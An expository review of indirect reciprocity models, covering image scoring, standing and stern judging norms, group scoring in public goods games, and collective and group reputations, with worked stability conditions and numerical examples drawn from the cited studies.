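# Indirect reciprocity with group scoring, tolerant scoring and reputation-based punishment: when each one stabilises cooperation

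## How reputation can make helping pay, and why the simplest rule fails

Indirect reciprocity is cooperation sustained by reputation, in which people help those they know to have helped others. Unlike in direct reciprocity, where two people take turns helping each other, the return comes from a third party. The biologist Richard Alexander coined the term and argued that moral systems grow out of it. Biologists and economists study it because humans routinely help strangers they will never meet again, which neither kinship nor repeated dealings between the same two people can explain.

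Most of the theory is about which rules for gaining and losing a good reputation keep people helping when anyone can switch to whatever behaviour benefits them more. Under the simplest rule, a single refusal to help gives a person a bad reputation. This rule fails to sustain cooperation once people make mistakes, and it is fragile even when they don't. Much of the later work is on fixing these problems.

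### The donation game

In the standard model, the donation game, two people meet once, one as donor and one as recipient. The donor may pay a cost c to give the recipient a larger benefit b. If the donor refuses, both get nothing. *Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity by Image Scoring / The Dynamics of Indirect Reciprocity* (Nowak and Sigmund, 1998) sets b = 1 and c = 0.1.

With those numbers, suppose each person acts once as donor and once as recipient, with different partners. Everyone ends up with 0.9 if all help and 0 if nobody does. A lone refuser among helpers gets 1, and a lone helper among refusers loses 0.1. Refusing saves 0.1 whatever the others do, so strangers who know nothing of each other have no material reason to help, although they would all be better off if everyone did.

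Reputation can give people a reason to help. If later donors help only people with a good name, and people get a good name by helping, then a donor who gives up 0.1 now has a chance of receiving 1 later.

### Norms, and what observers have to know

A social norm in these models combines an action rule, which determines what a donor does given the recipient's reputation, with an assessment rule, which determines how observers then update the donor's reputation. Three common action rules are ALLC (always help), ALLD (never help) and the discriminator, which helps good recipients and refuses bad ones. Reputations are usually either good (G) or bad (B), and a donor either cooperates by helping (C) or defects by refusing (D). R(X,A) is the probability that observers judge a donor good after the donor takes action A towards a recipient with reputation X. For example, R(G,D) = 0 means that a donor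 who refuses to help a good recipient is always judged bad.

Assessment rules differ in how much they require observers to know. Suppose a shopkeeper refuses a neighbour a favour. An observer with first-order information knows only that the shopkeeper refused. With second-order information, the observer also knows the neighbour's reputation, and can tell whether the shopkeeper refused a decent person or a notorious freeloader. Third-order information adds the shopkeeper's own previous reputation.

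Under public assessment everyone holds the same opinion of each person, while under private assessment each observer forms an opinion separately, and opinions may differ. *Evolutionary stability and resistance to cheating in an indirect reciprocity model* (Martinez-Vaquero and Cuesta, 2013) describes a typical set-up for each. In public assessment, one witness judges the act and gossip spreads that judgement to everybody. In private assessment, everybody watches the act and judges it independently.

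### Evolutionary stability depends on the list of rivals

A norm lasts only if people who abandon it do worse than people who keep it. The biologist John Maynard Smith formalised this idea as the evolutionarily stable strategy (ESS), which must meet two conditions. As restated in *The Good, the Bad and the Discriminator* (Brandt and Sigmund, 2005), the strategy must be a best reply to itself, and if a rival does equally well against it, the strategy must do better against that rival than the rival does against itself. Without the second condition, a rival that earns the same can spread by luck. Recent work on reputation often uses a simpler, stricter condition, which is that any rare alternative earns less once everyone uses the strategy.

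Whether a strategy is stable against "any rare alternative" depends on which alternatives the model allows. Discriminators can resist ALLD if it is the only rival, but they fail if ALLC is also allowed. Heller and Mohlin (2015) let players use every conceivable strategy, while donors saw only their partners' past actions, and found that defection was the only stable outcome. Berger and Grüne (2016), in *On the stability of cooperation under indirect reciprocity with first-order information*, give the intuition. If people see only past actions, a person's payoff depends only on how often that person has helped, so some rate of helping is best. If that rate is above zero, a newcomer who ignores everybody's record and helps at random at that rate can invade.

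Under public assessment, a strategy is usually tested only against rivals that act differently but accept the population's assessment rule. Glynatsi, Hilbe and Murase explain in *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise* (2025) that this is because a rare newcomer cannot change reputations that the whole population shares. Martinez-Vaquero and Cuesta also tested rivals that judge differently, using a model where each person judges for themselves. Every strategy that resisted rivals sharing its assessment rule also resisted rivals with other assessment rules. This supports testing only the shorter list, but their model allowed mistakes in action and none in judgment, so people with the same rule never disagreed about anyone's reputation. Whether the result holds when people judge privately and make mistakes in judgment remains open.

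### Image scoring and its flaw

Image scoring is the first-order rule that helping is good and refusing is bad, whoever the recipient is. In Nowak and Sigmund's simulations, each player started with a score of 0, gained a point for helping and lost a point for refusing. Each player's strategy was a threshold, the minimum score a recipient needed for the player to help. In each generation, 100 players had 125 random meetings, so each player took part in 2.5 on average and almost never met the same partner twice. Players then left offspring in proportion to their payoffs. The population started with a random mix of thresholds, and by generation 166 all players had the same strategy of helping anyone with a score of 0 or higher.

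Cooperation had emerged without repeated meetings, but it needed good information. When only about ten random onlookers saw each meeting, cooperative strategies made up 90% of the population over the long run in groups of 20, 47% in groups of 50 and 18% in groups of 100. In a simplified version with two reputations and only discriminators and ALLD, Nowak and Sigmund proved that discriminators can be stable only if the chance of knowing a recipient's score exceeds c/b.

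When one offspring in a thousand picked a strategy at random, cooperation and defection replaced each other in endless cycles. The scoring rule causes these cycles. A discriminator who refuses to help a recipient with a bad reputation gets a bad reputation too. Image scoring therefore penalises discriminators for the refusals that make defection unprofitable.

Consider first the case without mistakes. In a population of discriminators and ALLC players, everyone helps, so everyone is good and both types earn the same. The share of ALLC therefore drifts at random. Nowak and Sigmund analysed a version in which each generation plays two rounds and discriminators trust everyone in the first. An ALLD player saves the cost of helping twice, which is 0.2 in the running example, but loses the help of discriminators in round two, which is worth 1 times their share of the population. Defectors therefore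 decline as long as discriminators make up more than 20% of the population. If discriminators make up less than about 11%, defectors take over permanently.

Between the two thresholds, defectors spread at first, mostly at the expense of ALLC, but die out once they mostly meet discriminators. This leaves the population with more discriminators than before, and so better protected. Frequent small invasions by defectors therefore keep a cooperative population safe. An invasion is dangerous when it follows a long quiet period in which ALLC has become more common through drift.

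Players sometimes fail to help when they mean to, with a probability ε called the implementation error. Bad reputations then arise all the time, even among people with the best intentions. A discriminator keeps meeting players with bad reputations, refusing to help them, and getting a bad reputation as a result, whereas an ALLC player gets one only through their own mistakes. Brandt and Sigmund show that the discriminator's advantage over ALLD equals ALLC's advantage over ALLD multiplied by the fraction of recipients the discriminator tries to help, which is below one. So when ALLC does better than ALLD, it also does better than the discriminator, and when ALLC does worse than ALLD, so does the discriminator. Discriminating is never the best strategy, because under image scoring helping earns the same good reputation whoever receives the help.

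Panchanathan and Boyd (2003), in *A tale of two defectors*, concluded that image scoring cannot sustain indirect reciprocity once errors occur. In Brandt and Sigmund's model, a mixture of all three types can still persist for a while if information is good enough, until random shocks move it into the region where ALLD wins. Berger and Grüne find that cooperation also decays to zero in a population made up only of discriminators if each donor sees one past action of the recipient, however small the error rate.

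### Excusing a justified refusal

The standard fix comes from the economist Robert Sugden's 1986 idea of good standing. A person loses good standing by refusing to help somebody who has it, but not by refusing somebody in bad standing. Panchanathan and Boyd showed that a strategy based on standing is evolutionarily stable in the same error-prone setting where image scoring fails.

Observers who take the recipient's reputation into account can judge dealings with bad people in several ways. The three most important second-order norms all use the discriminator's action rule and judge dealings with good recipients exactly as image scoring does.

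| Norm | R(G,C) | R(G,D) | R(B,C) | R(B,D) | With rare assessment errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image scoring | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | Unstable |
| Simple standing | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | Stable, nearly everyone helps |
| Stern judging | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | Stable, nearly everyone helps |
| Shunning | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Stable, half of all donors help |

Under simple standing, a donor who meets a bad recipient gets a good reputation whether they help or refuse. Under stern judging, the donor gets a good reputation for refusing and a bad one for helping. Under shunning, the donor gets a bad reputation either way.

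A norm can be stable without producing much cooperation, and Shunning is an example. Murase (2024), in *Costly punishment sustains indirect reciprocity under low defection detectability*, calculates that Shunning can be stable while only half the population is good at any time. Let μ be the assessment error, the chance that a donor receives the opposite of the intended reputation. A donor who meets a good recipient becomes good unless there is an error, while a donor who meets a bad one becomes good only if there is an error. The population therefore settles at half good and half bad for any μ above zero, however small. Like image scoring, Shunning has R(B,D) = 0, so donors are still marked bad for justifiably refusing to help a bad recipient. Shunning resists invasion by ALLC only because donors who help a bad recipient are marked bad too.

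Ohtsuki and Iwasa searched all 4,096 combinations of 16 action rules and 256 assessment rules up to third order and found eight norms, the "leading eight", that are stable in the donation game and highly cooperative. Under all eight, good donors who help good recipients stay good, anyone who refuses a good recipient becomes bad, good donors can refuse bad recipients and stay good, and bad donors become good again by helping good recipients. These principles leave three judgments open, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 variants. Simple standing and stern judging are the only two of the eight that work with second-order information, and shunning is not one of the eight.

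Peña, Garcia and Handfield (2026), in *Cooperation thrives when moral judgment matches moral conduct*, extended the search to 1,048,576 combinations and to every symmetric two-player dilemma in which mutual cooperation is the best joint outcome. The combinations that were both highly stable and highly cooperative shared one property: observers judge people as good if and only if they follow the norm's own action rule. Stern judging has this property. Simple standing lacks it, because a donor who helps a bad recipient breaks the action rule but is still judged good. This leniency does not make the norm unstable in the donation game, but it lets ALLC invade in a stag hunt, where each player does best by matching the other's choice.

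### The baseline stability test

Murase gives a short derivation that explains why some rows of the table pass and others fail under public assessment.

In each round a person is equally likely to be donor or recipient. Each time they act as donor, observers give them a new reputation, which under a second-order norm doesn't depend on the old one. A reputation therefore matters only in the meetings where they are the recipient before their next turn as donor, and there is exactly one of these on average. In that meeting a discriminator gives b to someone with a good reputation and nothing to someone with a bad one, so a good reputation is worth b.

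Now compare a donor's options when facing a good recipient. Helping costs c and leaves the donor good with chance R(G,C), for a total of R(G,C)·b − c. Refusing costs nothing and yields R(G,D)·b. Helping pays when

[R(G,C) − R(G,D)] · b > c.

The same comparison for a bad recipient shows that refusing pays when

[R(B,C) − R(B,D)] · b < c.

A norm with the discriminator's action rule is stable if and only if both inequalities hold. Every norm in the table meets the condition for good recipients, since the bracket equals 1 and b exceeds c. For bad recipients, the bracket is 0 under simple standing and shunning and −1 under stern judging, so refusing gives the higher payoff under all three. Under image scoring the bracket is 1, so stability would require b to be smaller than c, which the donation game rules out.

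Errors shrink the brackets. With assessment errors, the difference between the two chances of a good name falls by the factor q = 1 − 2μ, the reliability of reputations, and helping a good recipient pays only if q·b > c. With b = 1 and c = 0.1 that leaves a lot of room, since q can fall as low as 0.1. Glynatsi and colleagues add two more kinds of mistake, the implementation error ε and the possibility that observers mistake a defection for help. Writing ξ for detectability, the chance that they see a defection as a defection, simple standing and stern judging are both stable exactly when

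b/c > 1 / [q · (1 − ε) · ξ].

If μ and ε are both 0.1 and ξ is 0.9, the benefit has to be about 1.54 times the cost. It is a little surprising that stern judging and simple standing share this bound, because stern judging tends to do better in evolutionary simulations. Glynatsi and colleagues suggest that it does better because deviants lose more under it. With error rates of 0.1, the average deviant fell further behind under stern judging than under simple standing.

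Passing this test means that cooperation survives once everybody practises it, but it doesn't explain how a population reaches that point. ALLD passes its own version of the test at any b and c, because a good reputation brings no benefit when nobody acts on it.

### What second-order norms cost

Second-order norms need more information to be stable. To judge a refusal, an observer must know the recipient's standing at that moment, which came from an earlier judgment that in turn required knowing an earlier recipient's standing. Somebody has to keep these labels up to date and pass them on truthfully. Brandt and Sigmund note that standing strategies are more mentally demanding than image scoring and work less well when observers misperceive what happened.

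Building or spreading reputations may also have a cost. Berger and Grüne cite Suzuki and Kimura (2013), who found that even an arbitrarily small cost of this kind makes cooperation impossible. The record of reputations is a public good, so each person gains by leaving its upkeep to others.

It is also unclear how far people judge this way. Berger and Grüne list several experiments in which subjects behaved much like image scorers, and Brandt and Sigmund call the experimental evidence for the standing strategy disappointing.

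Three kinds of extension change different parts of the basic scheme. Group scoring judges a person by how much their whole team contributed, so nobody needs to see what that person contributed. A related idea, group reputation, gives every member of a social group the same good or bad label. Tolerant scoring returns to first-order information but looks at several past actions, and still helps someone with up to k defections among them. Costly punishment lets the donor give up α to make the recipient lose β, as an alternative to helping or refusing. This makes a bad reputation more damaging when the loss of help alone is too weak a threat.

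## Scoring people by their team, and teams by their members

Second-order norms only work if someone can see what each person did, and joint work often hides this. If five people write a report together, outsiders can judge the report and find out who was on the team, but they can't tell who did the work and who did little. Group scoring only requires observers to know the team's total contribution.

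Someone who joins a team whose members have mixed reputations also needs a way to combine those reputations into one judgement, because their single choice affects every member. Models of collective reputation do this by counting the members with good reputations.

### A public goods game with sorting

*Stability of cooperation under image scoring in group interactions* (Nax, Perc and colleagues, 2015) replaces the two-person donation game with a public goods game. A population of N players splits into teams of s. Each player either keeps one unit or puts it into the team's pot. All members then share m times the pot equally, whether or not they contributed. If T members contribute, each contributor earns T·m/s and each defector earns 1 + T·m/s.

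The multiplier m lies between 1 and s, so a contribution raises the team's total earnings but returns less to the contributor than they put in. In the main simulations, N is 1,500, s is 5 and m is 4. Each contributed unit then becomes 4 units, of which every member gets 0.8, so the contributor loses 0.2.

| Contributors in the team | Each contributor earns | Each defector earns |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.0 | – |
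| 4 | 3.2 | 4.2 |
| 3 | 2.4 | 3.4 |
| 2 | 1.6 | 2.6 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 1.8 |
| 0 | – | 1.0 |

A lone defector among four contributors does better than anyone else in the table, including the members of a full team.

After every round each player gets a score of 1 or 0. A matching mechanism then ranks the players by score, breaks ties at random and fills the teams from the top, so that high scorers play with high scorers. Nax and colleagues compare three ways of setting the score:

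- Image scoring compares a player's contribution with the population average. Above the average gives a 1 and below it a 0, and a player exactly at the average keeps the old score. Since people contribute either one unit or nothing, contributors get a 1 and defectors a 0 unless everybody does the same thing.
- Group scoring compares the team's total with the average team's total, and gives all members the result. Observers need to know who was in which team and how much each team gave.
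- Hybrid scoring applies the individual rule to a player with probability w and the team rule with probability 1 − w.

Players ignore scores when deciding whether to contribute. Each one is either a contributor or a defector, and the two types spread by imitation. A player compares earnings with another player and copies the other's behaviour with a probability that rises with how much more the other earned. At the noise level in the simulations, a player who earned 0.1 less than the other has a 73% chance of copying, and one who earned 0.2 less has an 88% chance.

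Nobody in this model ever withholds help from a person with a bad score. A score only determines whom a player meets next. This removes the flaw that makes image scoring unstable in the donation game. The players also make no mistakes, so the success of scoring here doesn't contradict Panchanathan and Boyd.

### What happens to a defector's score

If 60% of the 1,500 players contribute, the average team of five makes 3 contributions. A team with four contributors and one defector makes 4, which is above average.

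Under group scoring, all five members get a score of 1. The defector, who has just earned 4.2, goes into the next round ranked alongside the best contributors in the population. Under image scoring, the defector's score drops to 0 because they gave 0 when the average person gave 0.6, while the four contributors get a 1.

Image scoring therefore separates contributors from defectors completely in one round. The 900 contributors fill 180 teams and earn 4.0 each, and the 600 defectors fill 120 teams and earn 1.0 each. Because contributors earn more, contributing then spreads by imitation.

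Group scoring misclassifies many people in the same population. If the teams formed at random, about a third of them give more than 3, and about 15% of the people in those teams are defectors. In the teams that give less than 3, about a third of the members are contributors who get a bad score. In every mixed team, each defector earns 1 more than each contributor. Defectors can benefit from other people's contributions under image scoring too, but group scoring also lets them share the good score those contributions earn.

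Accordingly, in the simulations with image scoring, contributors took over the whole population and the number of defectors fell exponentially. With group scoring, contributors died out from both starting shares that Nax and colleagues tried. They report that both results hold for other team sizes, population sizes, multipliers and imitation rules.

### Two qualifications

Image scoring doesn't quite eliminate defection in the equations. If only one defector remains, they get a 0 and land in the bottom team with four contributors. They earn 4.2, more than the 4.0 earned in a team of five contributors, so they are worth copying. A second defector would join the same team, and both would earn only 3.4. The calculation by Nax and colleagues settles at N/(1 − m + N·m/s) defectors, or about 1.25 people out of 1,500. In the simulations, chance presumably removes them.

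Nax and colleagues argue that near-full cooperation is unstable under group scoring because a defector with a score of 1 will probably keep it. This reasoning is weak when more than 80% of people contribute. The average team then gives more than 4, so a team with even one defector falls below the average and all five members lose their good score, including those who contributed. The argument works well when fewer than 80% contribute, and it explains why group scoring can't build cooperation up. But it doesn't show that near-universal cooperation would collapse, and the simulations are better evidence for that claim.

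### Universal defection

Everyone defecting is stable under all three rules. A lone contributor earns 0.8 while the others earn about 1.0, and a good score doesn't help because there are no other contributors to share a team with.

Image scoring makes this trap easy to escape, though. If two people start contributing at the same time, both get a score of 1, everyone else gets a 0, and the two share a team in the next round. With a multiplier of 4, each earns 1.6 there, while nearly all the defectors in the population earn 1.0. If the multiplier is 1.1, escaping takes a full team of five contributors, who earn 1.1 each, because four would earn only 0.88 each.

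### A little individual information goes a long way

Pure group scoring fails, but in a large population, contributors can take over under the hybrid even when w is very small. Nax and colleagues give a lower bound of w ≥ 2/N, or about 0.13% for 1,500 people. At that bound, an average of two people per round are scored on their own actions. The paper doesn't derive the bound, but a plausible reading is that two is the smallest number of contributors who can recognise each other.

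The parameter w is like a rate of spot checks. With w = 0.01, observers check 15 of the 1,500 players each round and judge everyone else by their team. Each check either moves a hidden defector out of the high scorers or raises the score of a contributor in a poor team. Teams without defectors slowly begin to form. Nax and colleagues say that a score's main purpose is to let contributors find each other, and that catching defectors is secondary.

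Meeting the bound is necessary but doesn't guarantee success. Sorting takes time, during which contributors lose ground to the defectors on their teams. Contributors take longer to die out in a large population. In small populations, cooperation drops abruptly to zero when w or m falls below a critical value, and the level of cooperation gives no advance warning.

The paper is inconsistent about how much the multiplier matters. Its introduction lists the rate of return among the key determinants, but according to its discussion, Nax and colleagues had shown it "to not matter". In the paper's simulations with w = 0.01, lower multipliers need larger populations, because they make defection more profitable and successful sorting less rewarding. With m = 4, a defector among four contributors earns 4.2, which is 0.2 more than a member of a full team of contributors. With m = 1.1, the defector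 earns 1.88, which is 0.78 more. Meanwhile, the advantage of being in a full team of contributors rather than a team of defectors falls from 3 to 0.1.

The results section describes the multiplier as irrelevant as long as there are many teams, but the discussion counts it as a factor that works against hybrid scoring. The most sensible reading is that the multiplier, like team size, stops mattering only when the population is big enough.

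*Reputation assimilation for sustaining cooperation* (2025) applies a similar blend to a public goods game in which players have fixed neighbours. Each player's reputation combines their own record with their neighbours' reputations.

### Who does the sorting?

Everything so far depends on the mechanism that groups high scorers together. Nax and colleagues acknowledge that they leave it outside the model, and that how a ranking of scores turns into a ranking of teams is an open question. This is a large omission because, if a mechanism reliably groups contributors together, they benefit from contributing almost by construction, and the scores only need to be accurate enough for the mechanism to work.

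Partner choice could produce team sorting. Roberts (2015), in *Partner Choice Drives the Evolution of Cooperation via Indirect Reciprocity*, compared two versions of image scoring. When donors and recipients were paired at random, cooperation and defection replaced each other in cycles, as in Nowak and Sigmund's simulations. When individuals could choose whom in their group to help, or help nobody, cooperation was almost maximal. Roberts modelled help from one person to another, so his model does not derive team sorting, but it suggests that people who are free to choose whom they associate with will sort themselves to some extent.

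*Groups and scores* (Duca and Nax, 2018) reports the first laboratory test of the theory, which used random teams instead of sorting. The experiment had 192 participants in Zurich, mostly students, in 12 sessions of 16. Each round, software randomly divided the 16 into teams of four, and each player decided whether to contribute. Everybody played 20 rounds without scores and then two more blocks of 20 rounds, usually with a different scoring rule in each. When there were scores, players saw their teammates' scores before deciding. Under image scoring, a player's score showed whether they had contributed in the previous round. Under group scoring, it was the share of their previous team that had contributed. In another version, teammates rated their team with up to three stars.

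Cooperation declined steadily under every rule, at about the same speed as in a control group without scores. The rules differed only slightly, and only in how many people contributed at the start.

Participants contributed more often when their teammates had higher scores, but on average less than 80% as often as they would have needed to for cooperation to hold steady. Each round therefore produced fewer good scores than the last, which gave people less reason to contribute in the next. Duca and Nax think the main cause is that a player can't refuse to help just one teammate. A player who withholds a contribution because one teammate has a bad score also takes money from the two who have good scores. Under group scoring, the refusal also lowers the scores of all three teammates.

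Duca and Nax conclude that the experiment confirms the negative prediction for group scoring and falsifies the positive one for image scoring. The second conclusion goes too far. In the 2015 model, a high score benefits a player because it brings better teammates. The experiment assigned teammates at random, so a high score helped only if the others chose to reward it. The experiment does show that scores alone don't get people to reciprocate in teams of four. A fair test of the theory would have to sort players into teams by score.

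Another way to single out free riders is to let people respond to them outside the team. Panchanathan and Boyd proposed this in 2004, in a model where one round of a public goods game comes before a series of pairwise meetings. In a pair, people can refuse to help a free rider without hurting anyone else, and the threat of losing that help can sustain contributions to the public good.

### Discriminating in a larger game

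A player who discriminates within a team must decide how many bad teammates to tolerate. The strictest rule is to contribute only if all of them have good reputations, which becomes less likely as the team grows. If each person has a good reputation with probability 0.9, independently of the others, four teammates are all good 66% of the time and nine teammates 39% of the time. Players in larger teams also need to know more reputations, which leaves more room for error.

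In small groups, strictness may even help. Suzuki and Akiyama's *Three-person game facilitates indirect reciprocity under image scoring* extended image scoring from two players to three. Suzuki summarises the work as showing that indirect reciprocity under image scoring is unstable in pairs but can be an evolutionarily stable strategy in games with more than two people. The strategy that does well is strict and helps only if all the other players are in good standing. This result depends on which rival strategies are considered, and a longer list might overturn it, as Heller and Mohlin's did for pairs.

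### Judging a team by its members

*Indirect reciprocity in the public goods game with collective reputations* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) makes the strictness of the discriminator adjustable. In each round, ten players drawn at random from a population of sixty play a public goods game. Each player counts the other nine as good if they see at least a fraction λ of them as good, and as bad otherwise. With λ = 0.6, for example, this takes at least six of the nine. The player then applies one of the leading eight norms as if the nine were a single recipient.

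Assessment is private. Onlookers judge each of the ten players in the same way, using their own opinions of the other nine. The ten players always see correctly who contributed, while each outsider sees the game with probability 0.9 and misreads any given action with probability 0.05.

Unlike group scoring, this model assumes that people can see individual contributions, so it doesn't help with the coauthored report where nobody knows who did the work. Observers also have more to remember than in the donation game, because to judge one contribution they need an opinion of each of nine other people.

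Wei and colleagues first kept everybody's strategy fixed. A third of the players played one of the leading eight strategies, a third played ALLC and a third played ALLD. They ran 200,000 rounds for each setting and averaged the results over 50 repetitions.

When λ is small, almost every team counts as good. Everyone except the ALLD players contributes, and the defectors are easy to identify. They become harder to identify as λ rises, and at high values most of the leading eight norms no longer distinguish them from people who follow the norm. This happens because a refusal counts as justified when the recipient is bad. At high λ the standard is strict and almost every team is bad, so almost every refusal looks justified, including those of ALLD players.

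How much this matters depends on the norm. Four of the eight, including simple standing and stern judging, let a person with a bad reputation regain a good one by refusing to cooperate with a bad team. At λ = 0.9, which in a ten-player game requires all nine others to be good, more than 70% of ALLD players had good reputations under these four norms. Under two other norms, defectors' reputations were almost random. Under the remaining two, staying and judging, defectors nearly always had bad reputations, but good reputations also became rare in general. Under judging, hardly anyone had a good reputation once λ reached 0.4.

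Strict standards can also hurt unconditional helpers (ALLC players). Under stern judging and three other norms, helping the bad damages a player's reputation, so when most teams count as bad, ALLC players lose their good name by contributing to them. The other four norms treat such contributions as good or at least don't penalise them, so ALLC players keep their reputation however strict the standard is.

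### Why a moderate standard works best

In a second step, players could switch by imitation between one leading-eight norm, ALLC and ALLD. Wei and colleagues varied λ and the return m/s, the amount each member gets back per unit contributed (0.8 in the earlier example with teams of five). Without reputations, ALLC beats ALLD only if this return exceeds (N − 1)/(N − s) = 59/50 = 1.18. The threshold is above 1 because contributors can't be their own teammates, so they meet slightly fewer contributors than defectors do.

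All eight norms sustained some cooperation at returns below 1.18, but only for certain values of λ. As λ rose from 0.1 to a moderate level, cooperation appeared at steadily lower returns. Just past the best value of λ, cooperation disappeared almost at once, except where the return was high enough to sustain it without reputations. So it's safer to set λ somewhat too lax than slightly too strict.

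A rough calculation shows the trade-off. Suppose each player has a good name with probability 0.7. A player with λ = 0.6 finds at least six good people among nine others 73% of the time. If one of the nine is a known defector, the chance falls to 55%. This reduction affects every game the defector plays, while any other player shares a game with that defector only about 15% of the time. With λ = 0.1, one good person among the nine is enough, so the chance is close to 100% either way and the defector is no worse off. With λ = 1, the chance is 4% without the defector and zero with them, so the defector is hardly worse off than anyone else, and there is hardly any cooperation to exploit.

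The norms that did best were the four of the leading eight that never let a person with a bad reputation recover by refusing a bad team. They are not the norms that look most attractive in the donation game. With λ at its best value, these four kept some cooperation going even when the return was below 0.5. Simple standing and stern judging struggled against ALLD because they let defectors clear their names by refusing bad teams. Preventing this requires third-order information, namely the refuser's own previous reputation.

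Still, the team setting helps all eight in one respect. Hilbe and colleagues found earlier that only three of them can sustain cooperation in pairwise games with private opinions. In those games, one mistaken bad opinion leads directly to a refusal. In a team, one bad opinion among nine usually doesn't change the overall judgement, so players can keep contributing while the mistake corrects itself.

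*Tolerant moral judgment drives evolution of collective action* (Radzvilavicius, 2021) used an earlier model of group reputations and found that only three of the norms studied in pairwise games could sustain contributions to a public good. When most people judged groups tolerantly, the only norm that worked was staying, which leaves reputations unchanged in ambiguous cases. All eight norms succeeded in Wei and colleagues' model, and the difference suggests that this success depends on how the model turns members' reputations into a judgment of the group.

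### One mistaken opinion

Wei and colleagues also worked out how a single error affects a population where everybody follows the same norm and nobody makes further mistakes. Everyone thinks well of everyone, except that one player, Ann, wrongly believes that Bob is bad.

If λ is at most (s − 2)/(s − 1), which is 8/9 for a game of ten, the population is certain to recover under all eight norms. Ann still sees eight good people out of nine in any game with Bob, so she keeps contributing and nobody thinks worse of her. When Bob next contributes in front of a team that Ann considers good, she corrects her opinion of him.

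Above 8/9, a team counts as good only if every member is good, and the outcome depends on the norm. Ann now counts any team that includes Bob as bad. Under norms that count helping the bad as bad, she also thinks badly of everyone who contributes in such a game, so more teams become bad in her eyes and her bad opinions spread. When she refuses to contribute to one of these teams, the others start to think badly of her. Good teams then become so rare for Ann that people get few chances to redeem themselves. With 60 players, the expected recovery takes more than 10¹³ rounds under two of the norms and more than 10³⁹ under stern judging. Under the four norms that don't count contributing to a bad team as bad, recovery is certain or almost certain.

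This matches how the best standard shifts in the evolutionary simulations. When observers misread actions more often, the best λ falls somewhat for several of the norms, because people need more tolerance to overlook each other's undeserved bad reputations. Whether outsiders see all of the games or only half makes little difference. The overall pattern also holds when the size of the game varies between two and ten players. In a two-player game, the standard has no effect because there is only one other person to judge.

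### Which standard would people adopt?

A moderate standard is best for the population as a whole, but people may not settle on it. Wei and colleagues tested this in populations where everyone followed the same norm but could choose between λ = 0.1, 0.4 and 0.7, copying whoever earned more.

Under the four norms that tolerate contributions to bad teams, all three standards did about equally well and cooperation stayed high.

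Under the four norms that disapprove, the strictest standard took over whenever the return on contributions was low. A strict player finds more teams unworthy and so contributes less often, but still takes an equal share of what more relaxed players put in. Once everyone was strict, cooperation was around 30% under stern judging and one other norm, and close to zero under the other two. Under stern judging, the more relaxed standards couldn't take over until the return exceeded 1.18, where players gain by contributing even without reputations.

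## One shared reputation for a whole social group

The teams in the models above last for a single round, and observers who judge a team by its members have to know every member's reputation. Villages, clans and firms last longer, and outsiders usually know much less about their members. A villager may know each neighbour's record but have only one opinion of everybody in the next village. Social psychologists call this outgroup homogeneity, the tendency to see members of other groups as more alike than they are.

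*Ingroup favoritism and intergroup cooperation under indirect reciprocity based on group reputation* (Masuda, 2012) adds group reputation to the donation game. Members of a group judge each other by their personal reputations, while outsiders give every member the same good-or-bad label. Each person therefore has both a personal and a group reputation, whereas under group scoring the team's score replaces the personal one.

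Masuda wanted to explain ingroup favouritism, which is helping members of one's own group more than outsiders. It often appears in experiments but is puzzling in theory, because everyone would earn more if people also helped outsiders.

### Three rules of judgement

The population consists of infinitely many groups, each infinitely large. In each round a donor meets a recipient, who belongs to the donor's own group with probability r_in. The donor looks at the recipient's own reputation if they share a group, and otherwise only at the label of the recipient's group.

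Observers use three separate assessment rules:

| Rule | Who judges | Which act they judge | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside rule | The donor's own group | Helping or refusing a fellow member | The donor's personal reputation |
| Outward rule | The donor's own group | Helping or refusing an outsider | The donor's personal reputation |
| Label rule | Other groups | Helping or refusing someone from a different group than the donor's | The label of the donor's group |

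All three rules are second-order. The inside rule depends on the recipient's personal reputation, and the other two depend on the label of the recipient's group. When two members of the same group meet, other groups draw no conclusion, because they don't know the recipient's personal reputation and so can't tell whether a refusal was justified.

Giving each group one shared reputation saves a lot of memory. In a town of 1,000 people divided into 20 clans of 50, each person has to remember 49 personal reputations and 19 clan labels, instead of the 999 personal reputations the standard model requires. An outside observer needs to know only which clans the donor and recipient belong to, whether the donor helped, and the label of the recipient's clan. But insiders also have to find out how their fellow members behave towards outsiders, which may be harder to observe than behaviour within the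 clan.

### The search

Each of the three assessment rules assigns good or bad to four situations: helping or refusing someone with a good or a bad reputation. That gives 16 possible versions of each rule and 16³ = 4,096 social norms. Masuda uses "social norm" for the three assessment rules alone, without the action rule. A donor's behaviour towards insiders can be ALLC, ALLD, discriminating, or the reverse of discriminating (helping only the bad). The same four options apply to outsiders, which gives 16 action rules and 65,536 combinations of norm and action rule.

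Masuda checked each of them by testing whether a lone newcomer with any of the 15 other action rules could earn as much as the residents. The only mistakes in the model are assessment errors, and the results apply when these are very rare. Without errors, ALLC and discriminators would earn the same.

Refusing everybody passes under all 4,096 norms and earns nothing. Masuda set aside the combinations that help only the bad, since these are ordinary combinations with the two labels exchanged, and found 588 stable ones with a positive payoff. No norm supports more than one of them. A population's norm therefore settles which kind of cooperation, if any, can last there. All 588 resist lone newcomers under the same condition:

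b · r_in > c.

### Where the condition comes from

In a population where everybody helps good insiders and members of good groups, a donor who helps loses c and gains a good personal reputation, but only insiders use that reputation. Outsiders use the group's reputation, which one person in an infinitely large group can't change. In the baseline stability test, a good personal reputation was worth b, the help received in one later meeting. Here it is worth r_in · b, because the donor in that meeting is an insider only with probability r_in.

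The same calculation applies when the recipient is an outsider. Outsiders never reward the donor personally for helping, so the donor's only self-interested reason to help is the opinion of the donor's own group.

Suppose b = 3 and c = 1, so the condition requires r_in to exceed one third. Someone who follows the norm earns 3 − 1 = 2 per round, counting one turn as donor and one as recipient. A lone defector gives nothing and loses all help from insiders, but outsiders keep helping because the group still has a good label. With r_in = 0.4, the help from outsiders is worth 0.6 × 3 = 1.8, so the defector earns less than those who follow the norm. With r_in = 0.3, it is worth 0.7 × 3 = 2.1, so the defector earns more than everyone else and cooperation breaks down.

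Assessment errors make the condition stricter, as they do in the baseline test. It becomes q · r_in · b > c, where q is again the reliability of reputations. An error rate of 10% gives q = 0.8, and r_in = 0.4 is then too low in this example because 0.8 × 0.4 × 3 = 0.96, which is less than c.

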